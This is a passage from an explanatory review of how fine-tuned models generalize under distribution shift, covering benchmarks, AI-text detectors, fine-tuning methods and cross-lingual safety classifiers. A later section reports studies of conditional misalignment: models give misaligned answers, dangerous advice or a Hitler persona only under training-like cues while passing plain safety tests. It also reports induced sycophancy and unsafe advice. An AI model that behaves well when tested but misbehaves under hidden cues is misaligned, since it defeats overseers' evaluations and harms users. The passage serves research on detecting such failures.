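A and B both lose 15 points, but only B does better on the shifted data than its source accuracy predicts. C has the worst effective robustness but is still the most accurate on the shifted data, so it is the best choice for a developer selecting on accuracy. Effective robustness is useful for judging whether a training method helps with shift in particular or improves models in general. It doesn't measure how well a model will do in deployment, and ordinary fine-tuned models score about 0 on it even when they all do badly on the shifted data.

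Language tasks show the same pattern to some extent. Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear relation on most GLUE-X tasks. Yuan and colleagues found one for all their pairs in sentiment analysis and named-entity recognition, and for most in toxicity detection. In their results, the slope is usually below 1, so the gap between source and shifted scores widens as models improve, even though both scores rise.

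A trend across many models leaves room for the kind of difference that D'Amour and colleagues warned about, between models with equal source scores. T5-base and ELECTRA-base have the same average source score in GLUE-X, 85.92. On the shifted data T5-base is ahead by about 2 points on average. On paraphrase (MRPC) it is ahead by 11, although the two were practically level on the source. (These are different architectures, though, rather than two runs of one pipeline.)

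### Where the line bends or breaks

On some pairs of datasets, the relation between original and shifted scores isn't a single line. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time, the number of training examples and the number of parameters they tuned. In question answering, shifted scores rose slowly as original scores improved, then faster after a turning point. When they trained on MNLI and tested on ANLI, a set that people wrote to fool models, accuracy on ANLI first fell as MNLI accuracy rose and then recovered, forming a V shape.

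GLUE-X provides only weak evidence of another reversed relation. Yang and colleagues describe source and shifted scores on MRPC as inversely correlated in their main text but very weakly correlated in an appendix. The scores they list for the 19 fine-tuned models have a positive correlation of about 0.6.

Better evidence that the relation can reverse comes from studies of what causes the reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy training data and nuisance features, which have no bearing on the right answer, can together be enough to make models with higher source accuracy less accurate on shifted data. The paper supports this with a proof about the error of linear classifiers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation is a moon-shaped curve instead of a line when the data contain a spurious correlation, meaning a cue that predicts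 the label in one group of examples but not in another.

A straight line in the overall scores can also hide a reversal within part of the data. Suppose 80% of the shifted comments are of an easy kind and 20% are of a kind on which a misleading cue fails:

| | Source | Easy comments | Comments where the cue fails | All shifted comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 85% | 80% | 60% | 76.0% |
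| Model 2 | 90% | 88% | 50% | 80.4% |

Model 2 is better on both the source data and the shifted data as a whole, as the line predicts, but it's 10 points worse for people who write the second kind of comment.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in existing benchmarks. They recorded which models classified which shifted examples correctly, then used an optimiser to pick a subset on which the models' source and shifted accuracy had the lowest possible correlation. For text they used CivilComments, which contains online comments labelled toxic or not, and 710 models ranging from BERT to GPT-2. Among the 52,823 shifted comments, they found a subset of about 25,000 on which the correlation was −0.3 or below. In a chest X-ray task, the correlation was 0.86 over all the shifted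 images and −0.60 on a subset containing more than 70% of them.

A search through thousands of examples can turn up a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one set of models and measured the correlation on others. They also tested random subsets, which kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong, where the correlation was close to zero. So neither chance nor difficulty alone explains the negative correlation. In an image task called PACS, the subset they found was only about 6% of the data, so the problem varies between datasets.

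Still, −0.3 is a weak correlation, and the optimiser needed the labels of the shifted data. The result shows that some benchmarks contain large reversed subsets, but not that the users of any particular service would fall into one. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint that the line is "often" an artefact of averaging, but in the conference version they say only that it "can be". Where group labels exist, it therefore makes sense for developers to plot the relation separately for each user group.

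### Fine-tuning and prompting in question answering

The largest of these comparisons on a language task is by Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested over 350 models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, was the source. The other 15 included questions about Reddit posts, New York Times articles, film plots and medical papers. They compared several ways of adapting a language model to the task:

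- In full fine-tuning, they added an output layer that marks where the answer begins and ends in the passage, and then trained the whole model.
- In prompt fine-tuning, they trained the existing model to write out the answer, with no new layer.
- In in-context learning, they put a few solved examples in the prompt and left the parameters alone.
- In zero-shot use, they gave the model only the passage and the question.

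Almost every model did worse on the other datasets than on SQuAD. Among fully fine-tuned models, the SQuAD score largely determined the score on the other datasets. Architecture made no visible difference, and size had no strong effect on effective robustness. The same relationship between scores held for methods that train only a small share of the parameters and for two methods designed to improve robustness. Yuan and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement from five robustness methods on BOSS.

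Models used zero-shot or with in-context learning did better on the shifted datasets than fully fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. Models prompt fine-tuned on a small number of examples fell in between.

The best fully fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context learner, and about the same on average on the shifted datasets. So the larger drop is not a reason to avoid fine-tuning, at least when comparing the best models of each kind. However, a developer who tests a fine-tuned model on SQuAD will overestimate its performance on other datasets by more than one who tests an in-context learner.

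In-context learners would also be expected to show a smaller gap because they are given few or no SQuAD examples, and so have little chance to learn the dataset's conventions, such as how long an answer should be. The two groups also contain different models, so differences in pre-training data could explain some of the difference between the groups.

The same GPT models lost effective robustness as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. This evidence is cleaner because the comparison holds the pre-trained model fixed, and it suggests that training on the source data specialises a model.

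Later comparisons of in-context learning with fine-tuning had mixed results. On BOSS, Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did better on the source data when there was enough of it, while large models with in-context learning did better on the shifted data. In GLUE-X, GPT-3.5 with one example per label fell from 78.4 on the ordinary test data to 66.9 on the shifted data. ELECTRA-large fell further, from 89.2 to 74.6, but still scored higher on both. GPT-3.5 may also have seen some of the test data in pre-training. Gupta and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, a few examples of natural language inference. Its accuracy stayed below 70% even on the ordinary test sets, and it failed most of the difficult ones.

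### A current case: detecting AI-written text

Most of the models above are old by now, but the pattern persists in newer applications. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell human writing from machine writing, using four recent benchmarks:

- IntelLabs contains peer reviews of scientific papers, with machine versions by five language models.
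- MAGE covers ten kinds of text, such as news, stories and Yelp reviews, and 27 generators.
- FAID contains student theses and paper abstracts.
- MIRAGE covers five kinds of text and 17 generators, but the detector trains on only 1,000 examples from it.

On held-out data from the same benchmark, this plain classifier matched or beat most of the specialised detectors that the benchmarks' creators proposed or recommended. On peer reviews by GPT-4o, for instance, it caught 100% of the machine texts while flagging 0.1% of the human ones, whereas the specialised detector caught 63.5% of the machine texts.

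Shen and colleagues then tested each detector on the other three benchmarks. The table gives recall on machine-written texts with the threshold set so that the detector flags 1% of human-written texts. In-distribution scores are in bold.

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | **99.9%** | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | **80.1%** | 3.8% | 24.2% |
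| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | **92.4%** | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | **78.4%** |

Detectors average 88% recall on the dataset they were trained on and 31% on the others. The peer-review detector has the best in-distribution score but is almost useless on MAGE. MAGE's greater difficulty explains little of this, because a detector trained on MAGE catches 80% of the machine-generated texts in MAGE.

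Transfer between two datasets also depends on which one the detector was trained on. Detectors trained on other datasets do fairly well on peer reviews, which are all of one kind, and badly on MAGE, which is varied. Differences in labelling rules may also affect transfer. MIRAGE labels human text as machine text if a model has polished its style. FAID has a separate class for text written jointly by humans and machines, and the comparison with two-class detectors counts that class as machine text. A detector trained on fully generated peer reviews could not have learned either convention.

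A shift between benchmarks changes both the topics and the generators. To isolate topic, Shen and colleagues trained on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested on the tenth, with the same generators throughout. Average recall was 58.8%, compared with 80.1% when training covered all ten. Recall ranged from 27.4% on one of the news sets to 86.6% on posts from a Reddit debating forum, which was higher than the in-distribution average. Results in FAID suggest that topic can matter more than the generator. One detector labelled 93.7% of FAID's ordinary test texts correctly. Its accuracy was 92.7% on academic text from unfamiliar generators, but fell to 72.7% on English exam essays from familiar ones.

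### Good ranking, bad threshold

In MAGE, the detectors' average AUROC fell from 0.982 in-distribution to 0.934 on held-out topics, which looks like a modest loss. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one, and guessing gives 0.5.

But the scores had shifted. Shen and colleagues pooled 10,000 texts from the ten rounds, half human and half machine. The detector scored 99.4% of them within 0.05 of 0 or 1, but only 69% of these confident judgements were correct. It gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written, so nearly all the confident errors were human texts classified as machine-written. If the detector scored student essays the same way, a school that flagged every essay at 0.95 or above would wrongly accuse about three in five of the students who wrote their own.

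The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If human texts score around 0.97 and machine texts around 0.999, the ranking is nearly perfect, but a threshold of 0.95 flags all of them as machine-written. So the detector kept most of its ability to rank texts but lost its calibration.

Even the recall figures somewhat overstate how well the detector would perform in deployment. To hold the false-positive rate at 1%, the researchers had to set the threshold using labels from the test data. An operator who applies the old threshold to a new topic has no such labels, so the false-positive rate may not stay at 1%.

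### When shift costs nothing, and when more data does not help

Scores do not always fall on a new dataset. Shen and colleagues tested the MAGE-trained detector on HC3, a collection of answers by people and by an early version of ChatGPT on finance, medicine and other subjects. Recall at 1% false positives averaged 89.6%, higher than on MAGE itself. HC3 has a single, early generator and is probably easier. This result matches the older finding that scores can stay almost the same when the dataset changes. It is also another reason to consider difficulty, since a detector can appear to transfer perfectly because the new test is easier.

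A natural remedy is to train on more sources. Shen and colleagues combined three benchmarks, tested on the fourth, and compared AUROC with the best detector trained on any single benchmark:

| Held-out benchmark | Best pooled detector | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| MAGE | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| FAID | 0.828 | 0.920 |
| MIRAGE | 0.868 | 0.828 |

Pooling helped on MIRAGE, hurt on FAID and made practically no difference on the other two. Comparing pooling with the best single source is a little unfair, since nobody could know in advance which source that would be, and choosing one at random would usually do worse than pooling. Still, the three pooled benchmarks came nowhere near covering what MAGE contains. The highest score on MAGE, 0.725, came from a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, probably because MAGE includes text from models of that era.

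A modest amount of labelled data from the new setting helped more. When Shen and colleagues trained the FAID detector further on a validation set of the exam essays, its accuracy on them rose from 72.7% to 91.5%. The detector could therefore learn to classify the essays, and most of the earlier loss occurred because its original training did not transfer well to them. On MAGE's held-out topics, adapting the detector to ten labelled examples of each class raised average recall only from 58.8% to 62.5%. Combining the adapted detector with the original one raised it to 69.0%.

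The experiments across benchmarks and across MAGE's topics used one random seed each, so differences of a point or two mean little, but a fall from 99.9% to 3.4% is too large to dismiss on those grounds. The RoBERTa models tested were also small, with at most 355 million parameters. Gupta and colleagues' experiments with models of up to 13 billion parameters give some reason to think that size alone would not remove the problem. Their larger models passed more tests of basic skills, such as handling negation, but the gains levelled off, and on some tests accuracy fell by 10% from one size to the next.

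## Training experiments: how the method of fine-tuning affects transfer

Comparisons between benchmarks mostly vary the data, while other experiments keep the task fixed and vary the training. These experiments change the random seed, which parameters are updated and in what order, or whether the model learns from supplied answers or its own. The best-understood results come from image models and small language models. Some recent work uses larger language models in which researchers have planted specific behaviour.

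### One model, 100 seeds

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT model 100 times on MNLI. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On held-out MNLI data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and each pair of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

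They then tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic set designed to detect shortcuts that work on MNLI. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all of its words. It fails on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the 100 models' accuracy on such pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

| Pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
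|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The 66-point spread is an example of underspecification, and it arises because MNLI contains few examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. All 100 models failed on passives, whatever their seed. HANS consists of sentences written to make shortcuts fail, so the spread is probably much larger than a developer would see after an ordinary change of topic.

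Models that do well on the overlap pairs and models that do badly seem to be two distinct kinds rather than points on a continuum. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two kinds lie in separate basins, which are regions of parameter settings with low training loss, separated by settings with higher loss.

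Picking the seed with the best validation score is unlikely to help a developer find a model that handles swapped subjects and objects. The developer has to test for that directly. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the paraphrase dataset MRPC. For the smaller model, the top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09% better than average on the test set, even though both sets come from the same source. Most of the apparent differences between its seeds came from which examples the test happened to contain. The larger model's seeds did differ in true accuracy, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08%, compared with 0.21% for the smaller model.

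### How full fine-tuning distorts features

In a classifier built on a pre-trained model, the pre-trained layers turn the input into features (numbers that summarise it), and a new output layer turns the features into a label. The output layer usually starts with random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) argues that training all the layers at once from this starting point damages the features unevenly.

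A tiny model can illustrate the effect. Each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the right answer is their sum. The pre-trained layer computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature already equals the right answer. The output layer multiplies the feature by v, which should be 1 but starts at 0. Every fine-tuning input is (1, 0), and every deployment input is (0, 1).

1. At the start the model outputs 0 for the training input, so its error is 1.
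2. Training can raise the output by raising either v or b₁, and it raises both.
3. It leaves b₂ alone. The second number is 0 in every training input, so b₂ has no effect on the training loss.
4. Training ends when v × b₁ = 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1 throughout, which gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27.
5. For the deployment input, the model outputs v × b₂ ≈ 0.79, when the right answer is 1.

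| | v | b₁ | b₂ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train everything | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Train only the output layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both models are perfect on the training input. The fully trained model fails on the other input because training changed the features only for the training input, and the output layer adapted to those changes.

Kumar and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with many inputs and features. The gradient for the feature layer is

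∇_B L = 2v(Y − XBv)ᵀX

where X holds the training inputs, Y the right answers, B the feature weights and v the output weights. The factor X on the right means that training changes B only in directions that the training inputs span. Features of an input at right angles to all of them never move. The proof gives a minimum error on shifted data that applies at every moment of training, so stopping early can't remove it. This minimum gets larger the further the initial output layer is from the right one.

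That suggests we can fix the problem by training the output layer alone first (called linear probing), then training the whole model. In the tiny model, v reaches 1 during the first stage, so the second stage has no error left to correct and b₁ stays at 1. Real pre-trained features are imperfect, so the second stage does change them, but it has less error to correct.

### What the image experiments found

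Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on ten distribution shifts, all of them in image classification. One model, for example, learned to recognise objects in sketches and then had to recognise them in photographs, clip art and paintings. These are the average accuracies:

| | Source data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Train everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the output layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
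| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning scored 2 points higher than output-layer training on the source data but averaged 7 points lower on the shifted data. On the sketches, it scored 55.5% against 79.7% for output-layer training, and without them the 7-point gap would be 5 points. The two-stage method matched or beat full fine-tuning on all ten shifts.

The ranking of full fine-tuning and output-layer training reversed where the theory implies it should. On CIFAR-10.1, a near copy of the source dataset, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and output-layer training 82.7%. With weaker pre-trained features, full fine-tuning also scored higher on a shift between kinds of animal, by 71% to 66%. So the advice to leave pre-trained features unchanged applies when the features are good and the shift is large.

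The direct measurement of distortion is less convincing. On the animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of source images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted images' features moved less, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear theory some features don't move at all. The two-stage method moved both about 20 times less. These measurements fit a simpler explanation just as well, that large changes to good features are harmful wherever they happen.

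### Does it carry over to language?

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and tested it on several language datasets. They found another reason the two-stage method protects features. Training the output layer alone makes its weights larger. In their approximation, the change in the features is proportional to the size of those weights, while the change in the model's output is proportional to the square of that size. Doubling the weights therefore lets the model make the same correction to its output with half the change to its features.

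The larger weights also make the model's predicted probabilities less accurate. Tomihari and Sato correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the output scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. But fitting that constant requires labelled data, and a constant fitted on the source data may not suit a new population of users.

Awadalla and colleagues' question-answering results only partly fit the feature-distortion account. Models with a new output layer lost more performance on shifted data than prompt fine-tuned models, as the account predicts, although the prompt fine-tuned models also trained on fewer examples. But methods that update only a small share of the parameters showed the same relationship between performance on original and shifted data as full fine-tuning, which fits poorly with the idea that smaller changes protect transfer.

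The account also applies less directly to a guard model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" as a word, because such a model uses its existing output layer and fine-tuning doesn't start from random output weights. The features may still change more for familiar inputs than for others, but the initial error that drives the change should be smaller.

### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer can also repair some of the damage after training by averaging the parameters of the original model, θ₀, with those of the fine-tuned one, θ₁:

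θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The average is the original model when α = 0 and the fine-tuned model when α = 1. Kumar and colleagues cite Wortsman and colleagues, who found that, in image models, such averages reduce the trade-off between accuracy on source data and accuracy on shifted data.

The tiny model again shows why this can work. Suppose the original has a suitable output layer, so its values are v = b₁ = b₂ = 1. Averaging it equally with the fully trained model gives v ≈ 0.89, b₁ ≈ 1.14 and b₂ = 1. The output for the deployment input rises from 0.79 to 0.89, which halves the error, while the output for the training input goes from 1 to about 1.01. (Here the original is perfect and nobody would need the average. In practice the original is worse at the trained task, so there is something to trade.)

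The method needs an original model that can already attempt the task in the same output format, so it doesn't work with a new, random output layer. The two models must also be in the same basin, since the average of two good models from different basins can perform badly. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point often share a basin, but the BERT runs show that they don't always.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

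All the methods so far are supervised. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) that the choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) affects transfer. One task was a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24. They trained models with one rule for the value of face cards and tested them with another. RL improved performance under the new rule, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it. The RL runs started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning to teach it the output format, so the result supports using RL after supervised fine-tuning rather than instead of it.

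*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the explanation. In the original experiment, the prompt stated the card rule, but the rule was the same in every training example. A supervised model could ignore the stated rule without doing worse in training, and it kept applying the old rule when the rule changed. When the training prompts contained varied rules, supervised models transferred well to new ones. On this view, much of the difference came from narrow training data, which a developer can fix without changing the fine-tuning method.

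*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that RL damages a model's earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does at the same level of performance on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers from its original ones, and RL tends to keep them close. This is useful to a company that wants its support-ticket model to still handle Portuguese after fine-tuning. But the finding is about earlier abilities, and doesn't establish that the new skill will work on new kinds of ticket.

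### When training selects among behaviours

If RL mostly makes some of a model's existing behaviours more common, its effect outside the training data depends on what those behaviours do there. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models that fail badly outside the training data for this reason.

The researchers started with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and multiple-choice science questions. Each question carried one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", which had no bearing on the answer. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model two characters. Alice answers correctly on A and refuses on B, and Bob does the reverse. Each reply begins with the character's name, so the researchers could see which character the model was using. After training on 1,500 examples, the model used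 each character about half the time.

Then they ran RL on questions labelled A only, with a reward for correct answers:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on A | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy on B | 40% | 0% |
| Replies as Alice | about 50% | nearly 100% |

A held-out test on A would show a gain of 23 points. Meanwhile the model has stopped answering the same questions under the other label. RL on B had the opposite effect. The model had not lost the ability to answer, since A and B contain identical questions. (Nor had it gained any on A, because the original Gemma scored 65.1% before any of this training.)

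The mathematics is that of a weighted mixture. Let wᵢ be the share of replies from character i, written as a softmax of adjustable scores ηᵢ, and let rᵢ be that character's average reward on the training questions. Gradient ascent changes each score at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. If Alice earns 0.6 on A, Bob earns 0 and each has half the weight, then r̄ is 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Over time, every character with less than the highest reward disappears. Rewards on B don't appear in the equation, so nothing protects performance there.

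Barzdukas and colleagues also built a version with six labels and twenty characters, each of which answers questions with three of the labels. RL on A, D and F raised accuracy on those three to about 60% and reduced it to zero on B, C and E. In another version the labels were years, and each character refused questions dated after its own cutoff. RL on questions from 2025 improved results for 2025, and further RL on questions from 2026 improved results for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. This resembles the situation of a developer who keeps retraining on last year's traffic while the deployed model receives this year's. However, none of the characters answered questions from 2027, so RL could not have improved accuracy on that year by selecting a different character.

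The basic result held for three other models, of up to 27 billion parameters. It also held when the two distributions were different question sets instead of labels, and largely held when the characters differed in the language of their reasoning (English or Chinese) instead of by name. The researchers found it hard to make all these changes at once. They describe the models as existence proofs that may not closely resemble natural failures. Ordinary fine-tuning data don't contain equal numbers of examples that refuse and answer the same question. The mechanism might still carry over if a model has picked up different habits for different contexts and training rewards it in only one of them.

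### Clean tests and training-like contexts

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined habits of this sort that nobody had explicitly tied to a label. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues studied three common remedies and found that after each one, a model can behave normally on standard tests but still behave badly in contexts that resemble the training data.

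One remedy is to dilute the bad data with good data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. They asked them plainly and also with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

| | Plain questions | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
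|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The figures for plain questions hold for every mixture up to 90% insecure code. A developer who tested only with plain questions would conclude that the dilution had worked.

The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another dataset, only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. After fine-tuning on a version with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the road trip in a question about being bored was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

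In these results, the problem arises on deployment inputs that resemble part of the training data but not the safety test. The safety test had no coding requests, though a held-out sample of the training mixture would have included them. The usual worry about distribution shift is the opposite, that deployment inputs will be unlike the training data.

Training afterwards on 10,000 helpful conversations worked better, but 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers to questions in Python format were still misaligned, about ten times the rate for plain questions. That is only about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), so it is weak evidence of a practical problem.

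The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour look requested or acceptable. In one test, the training data included 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to prompts in the format of those questions. When the training prompts included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most training runs almost never did so. But when the same instruction appeared in the test prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and some runs gave the name even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Results again varied widely by seed. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some runs never gave the name and others gave it up to 90% of the time. With a differently worded inoculation, far fewer prompts triggered the behaviour.

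RL trains a model on its own answers and also uses a reward, and one further experiment separates the two. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculating instruction. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on one set or the other. With the instruction repeated at test time, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after training on its own replies and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Similar training on its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. So the source of the answers can matter even without RL, though not reliably.

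These experiments are closer to ordinary training than the Alice and Bob models, because nobody taught the models to misbehave on fishing trips and real training sets mix small amounts of bad data with a lot of good data. But the bad data were uniform, deliberate and usually far more common than a careful developer would allow, although the effect persisted with 5% insecure code. The effect also varied between models. After training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test question had a similar classroom framing, while GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a commercial model would fail, but the experiments show that a clean result on plain questions can't rule out a problem in coding sessions.

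### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

If a learned behaviour spreads beyond its training topic in a regular pattern, a developer could estimate the spread without testing every topic. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for such a pattern. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give either unsafe advice or sycophantic answers on one topic, such as medicine. Another language model then judged how often the fine-tuned models behaved the same way on other topics.

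After the same transformation, the rates followed a line, as Miller and colleagues had found for accuracy. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, the rate on the new topic might rise from 16% to 50% when the rate on the training topic rises from 50% to 98%. When Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the five models, the line explained at least 90% of the variation for each of the 14 pairs of topics in their main comparison.

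Predicting results for a new model is harder than fitting a line to models already measured. When a line fitted on four models was used to predict the fifth, the median R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. The slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models. A developer who relied on the pooled line could therefore mispredict a particular model's results by a wide margin.

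Changing the learning rate, training time or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved models along the line. These changes reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it. The choice of which layers to train changed the slope. For OLMo-3-7B, trained on medicine and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 when training changed only the first three layers, 0.82 when it changed all of them and 0.69 when it changed only the last three. Across the five models, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons.

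Sycophancy, by contrast, appeared on new topics about as often as on the training topic, whichever layers changed. The effect of depth therefore depends on the behaviour, and nobody has a good explanation for this yet. When Mukherjee and colleagues induced unsafe advice by altering a model's internal activations directly, the middle layers had the most effect and the slope showed no trend with depth, which does not fit the obvious guess that broad behaviour is stored in the early layers.

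A much smaller experiment suggests that not every side effect follows a line. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to survey questions. The improvement carried over more to related topics than to unrelated ones, but a version trained on quiz-show answers became worse at creative tasks.

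The line also describes differences between topics, averaged over ordinary questions. In the mixtures of code and conversation, the misaligned answers appeared when the question's format changed but its topic did not. A developer who fitted a line to plain questions on medicine, sport and cookery would have had no data on the effect of changing the format.

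## Cross-lingual experiments: classifiers trained in some languages and used in others

Labelled examples of harmful messages are plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages. Developers therefore often fine-tune a multilingual model on labelled examples in one or a few languages and use the classifier in languages for which they have none, which is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. A good score in English is no evidence that such a classifier works in Hindi. If it does work in Hindi, that is because of what the model learned before fine-tuning.

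### How English labels can work in Hindi

Many of these classifiers start from XLM-R, an encoder that turns a text into a list of numbers called its representation. XLM-R learned by predicting hidden words in unlabelled text from 100 languages. It uses the same layers and the same vocabulary of word pieces for every language. Names, numerals and borrowed words often consist of the same pieces in several languages, and related languages share many more. Because of this shared vocabulary and these shared layers, a sentence and its translation tend to get similar representations.

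XLM-R's representations of the same text in different languages match only partially. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) translated one set of prompts into 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's representations of the prompts in each language. The averages would have been nearly identical if the representations depended only on meaning, but they differed enough for a clustering algorithm to sort the languages into eight groups, such as an Indic group and an East and Southeast Asian group.

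Fine-tuning adds an output layer that draws one boundary through this space for all languages at once. A simplified formula shows when that boundary also works in a new language. Suppose that a message's representation is x = h·u + v_L, where h is how harmful the message is, u is the direction that encodes harm, and v_L is a shift common to all texts in language L. An output layer with weights w and bias b then gives the score

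w·x + b = h(w·u) + w·v_L + b

The term w·v_L is an offset for each language. Suppose b is 0, the classifier flags scores above 0, and the harm part contributes +2 for a typical harmful message and −2 for a harmless one. With no offset, the classifier gets both right. With an offset of +3, the messages score 5 and 1, so it flags both, although the harmful one still scores higher. Training on English labels alone does nothing to keep the offset small in Hindi. If the model also encodes harm in Hindi in a somewhat different direction from u, the scores of harmful and harmless messages move closer together, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

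### What weakens the transfer

The alignment comes from pre-training, so it is weaker for languages with little pre-training text. The tokenizer also splits more of these languages' words into fragments that mean little by themselves, because only common strings get pieces of their own. The same happens in languages with many inflected forms. Bansal and Mishra think this explains why Icelandic, although written in the Latin alphabet, scored lowest of the 11 new languages they tried with their larger model. Galician and Slovenian, also in Latin script, did about as well as English. A language with its own script shares fewer pieces with the training languages.

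Better alignment wouldn't help where a phrase is a threat in one country and a joke in another, because the classifier would treat both uses the same way.

How well a classifier transfers depends on the training language as well as the target language. Bansal and Mishra trained separate classifiers on Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi translations of the same data and tested each on 15 Indic languages. The Hindi classifier had an average F1 of 85.6, compared with 84.8 for Kannada and 78.0 for Sindhi, which has the least text of the three. The Sindhi classifier still scored 85.6 in Sindhi itself, so it had learned the task but transferred less well to other languages.

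In *Don't Use English Dev* (2020), Keung and co-authors reported that scores on English development data, which people used to choose between versions of a model, were a poor guide to scores in the target language. Underspecification would lead us to expect this.

### Thirteen training languages and eleven new ones

Bansal and Mishra used their clusters to choose training languages. They took one or two well-resourced languages from each, 13 in all, translated an English safety dataset of 30,000 examples into them, and fine-tuned XLM-R in two sizes. They then tested these guards on translations of six English safety benchmarks into 11 languages that were absent from the fine-tuning data. These are the average F1 scores:

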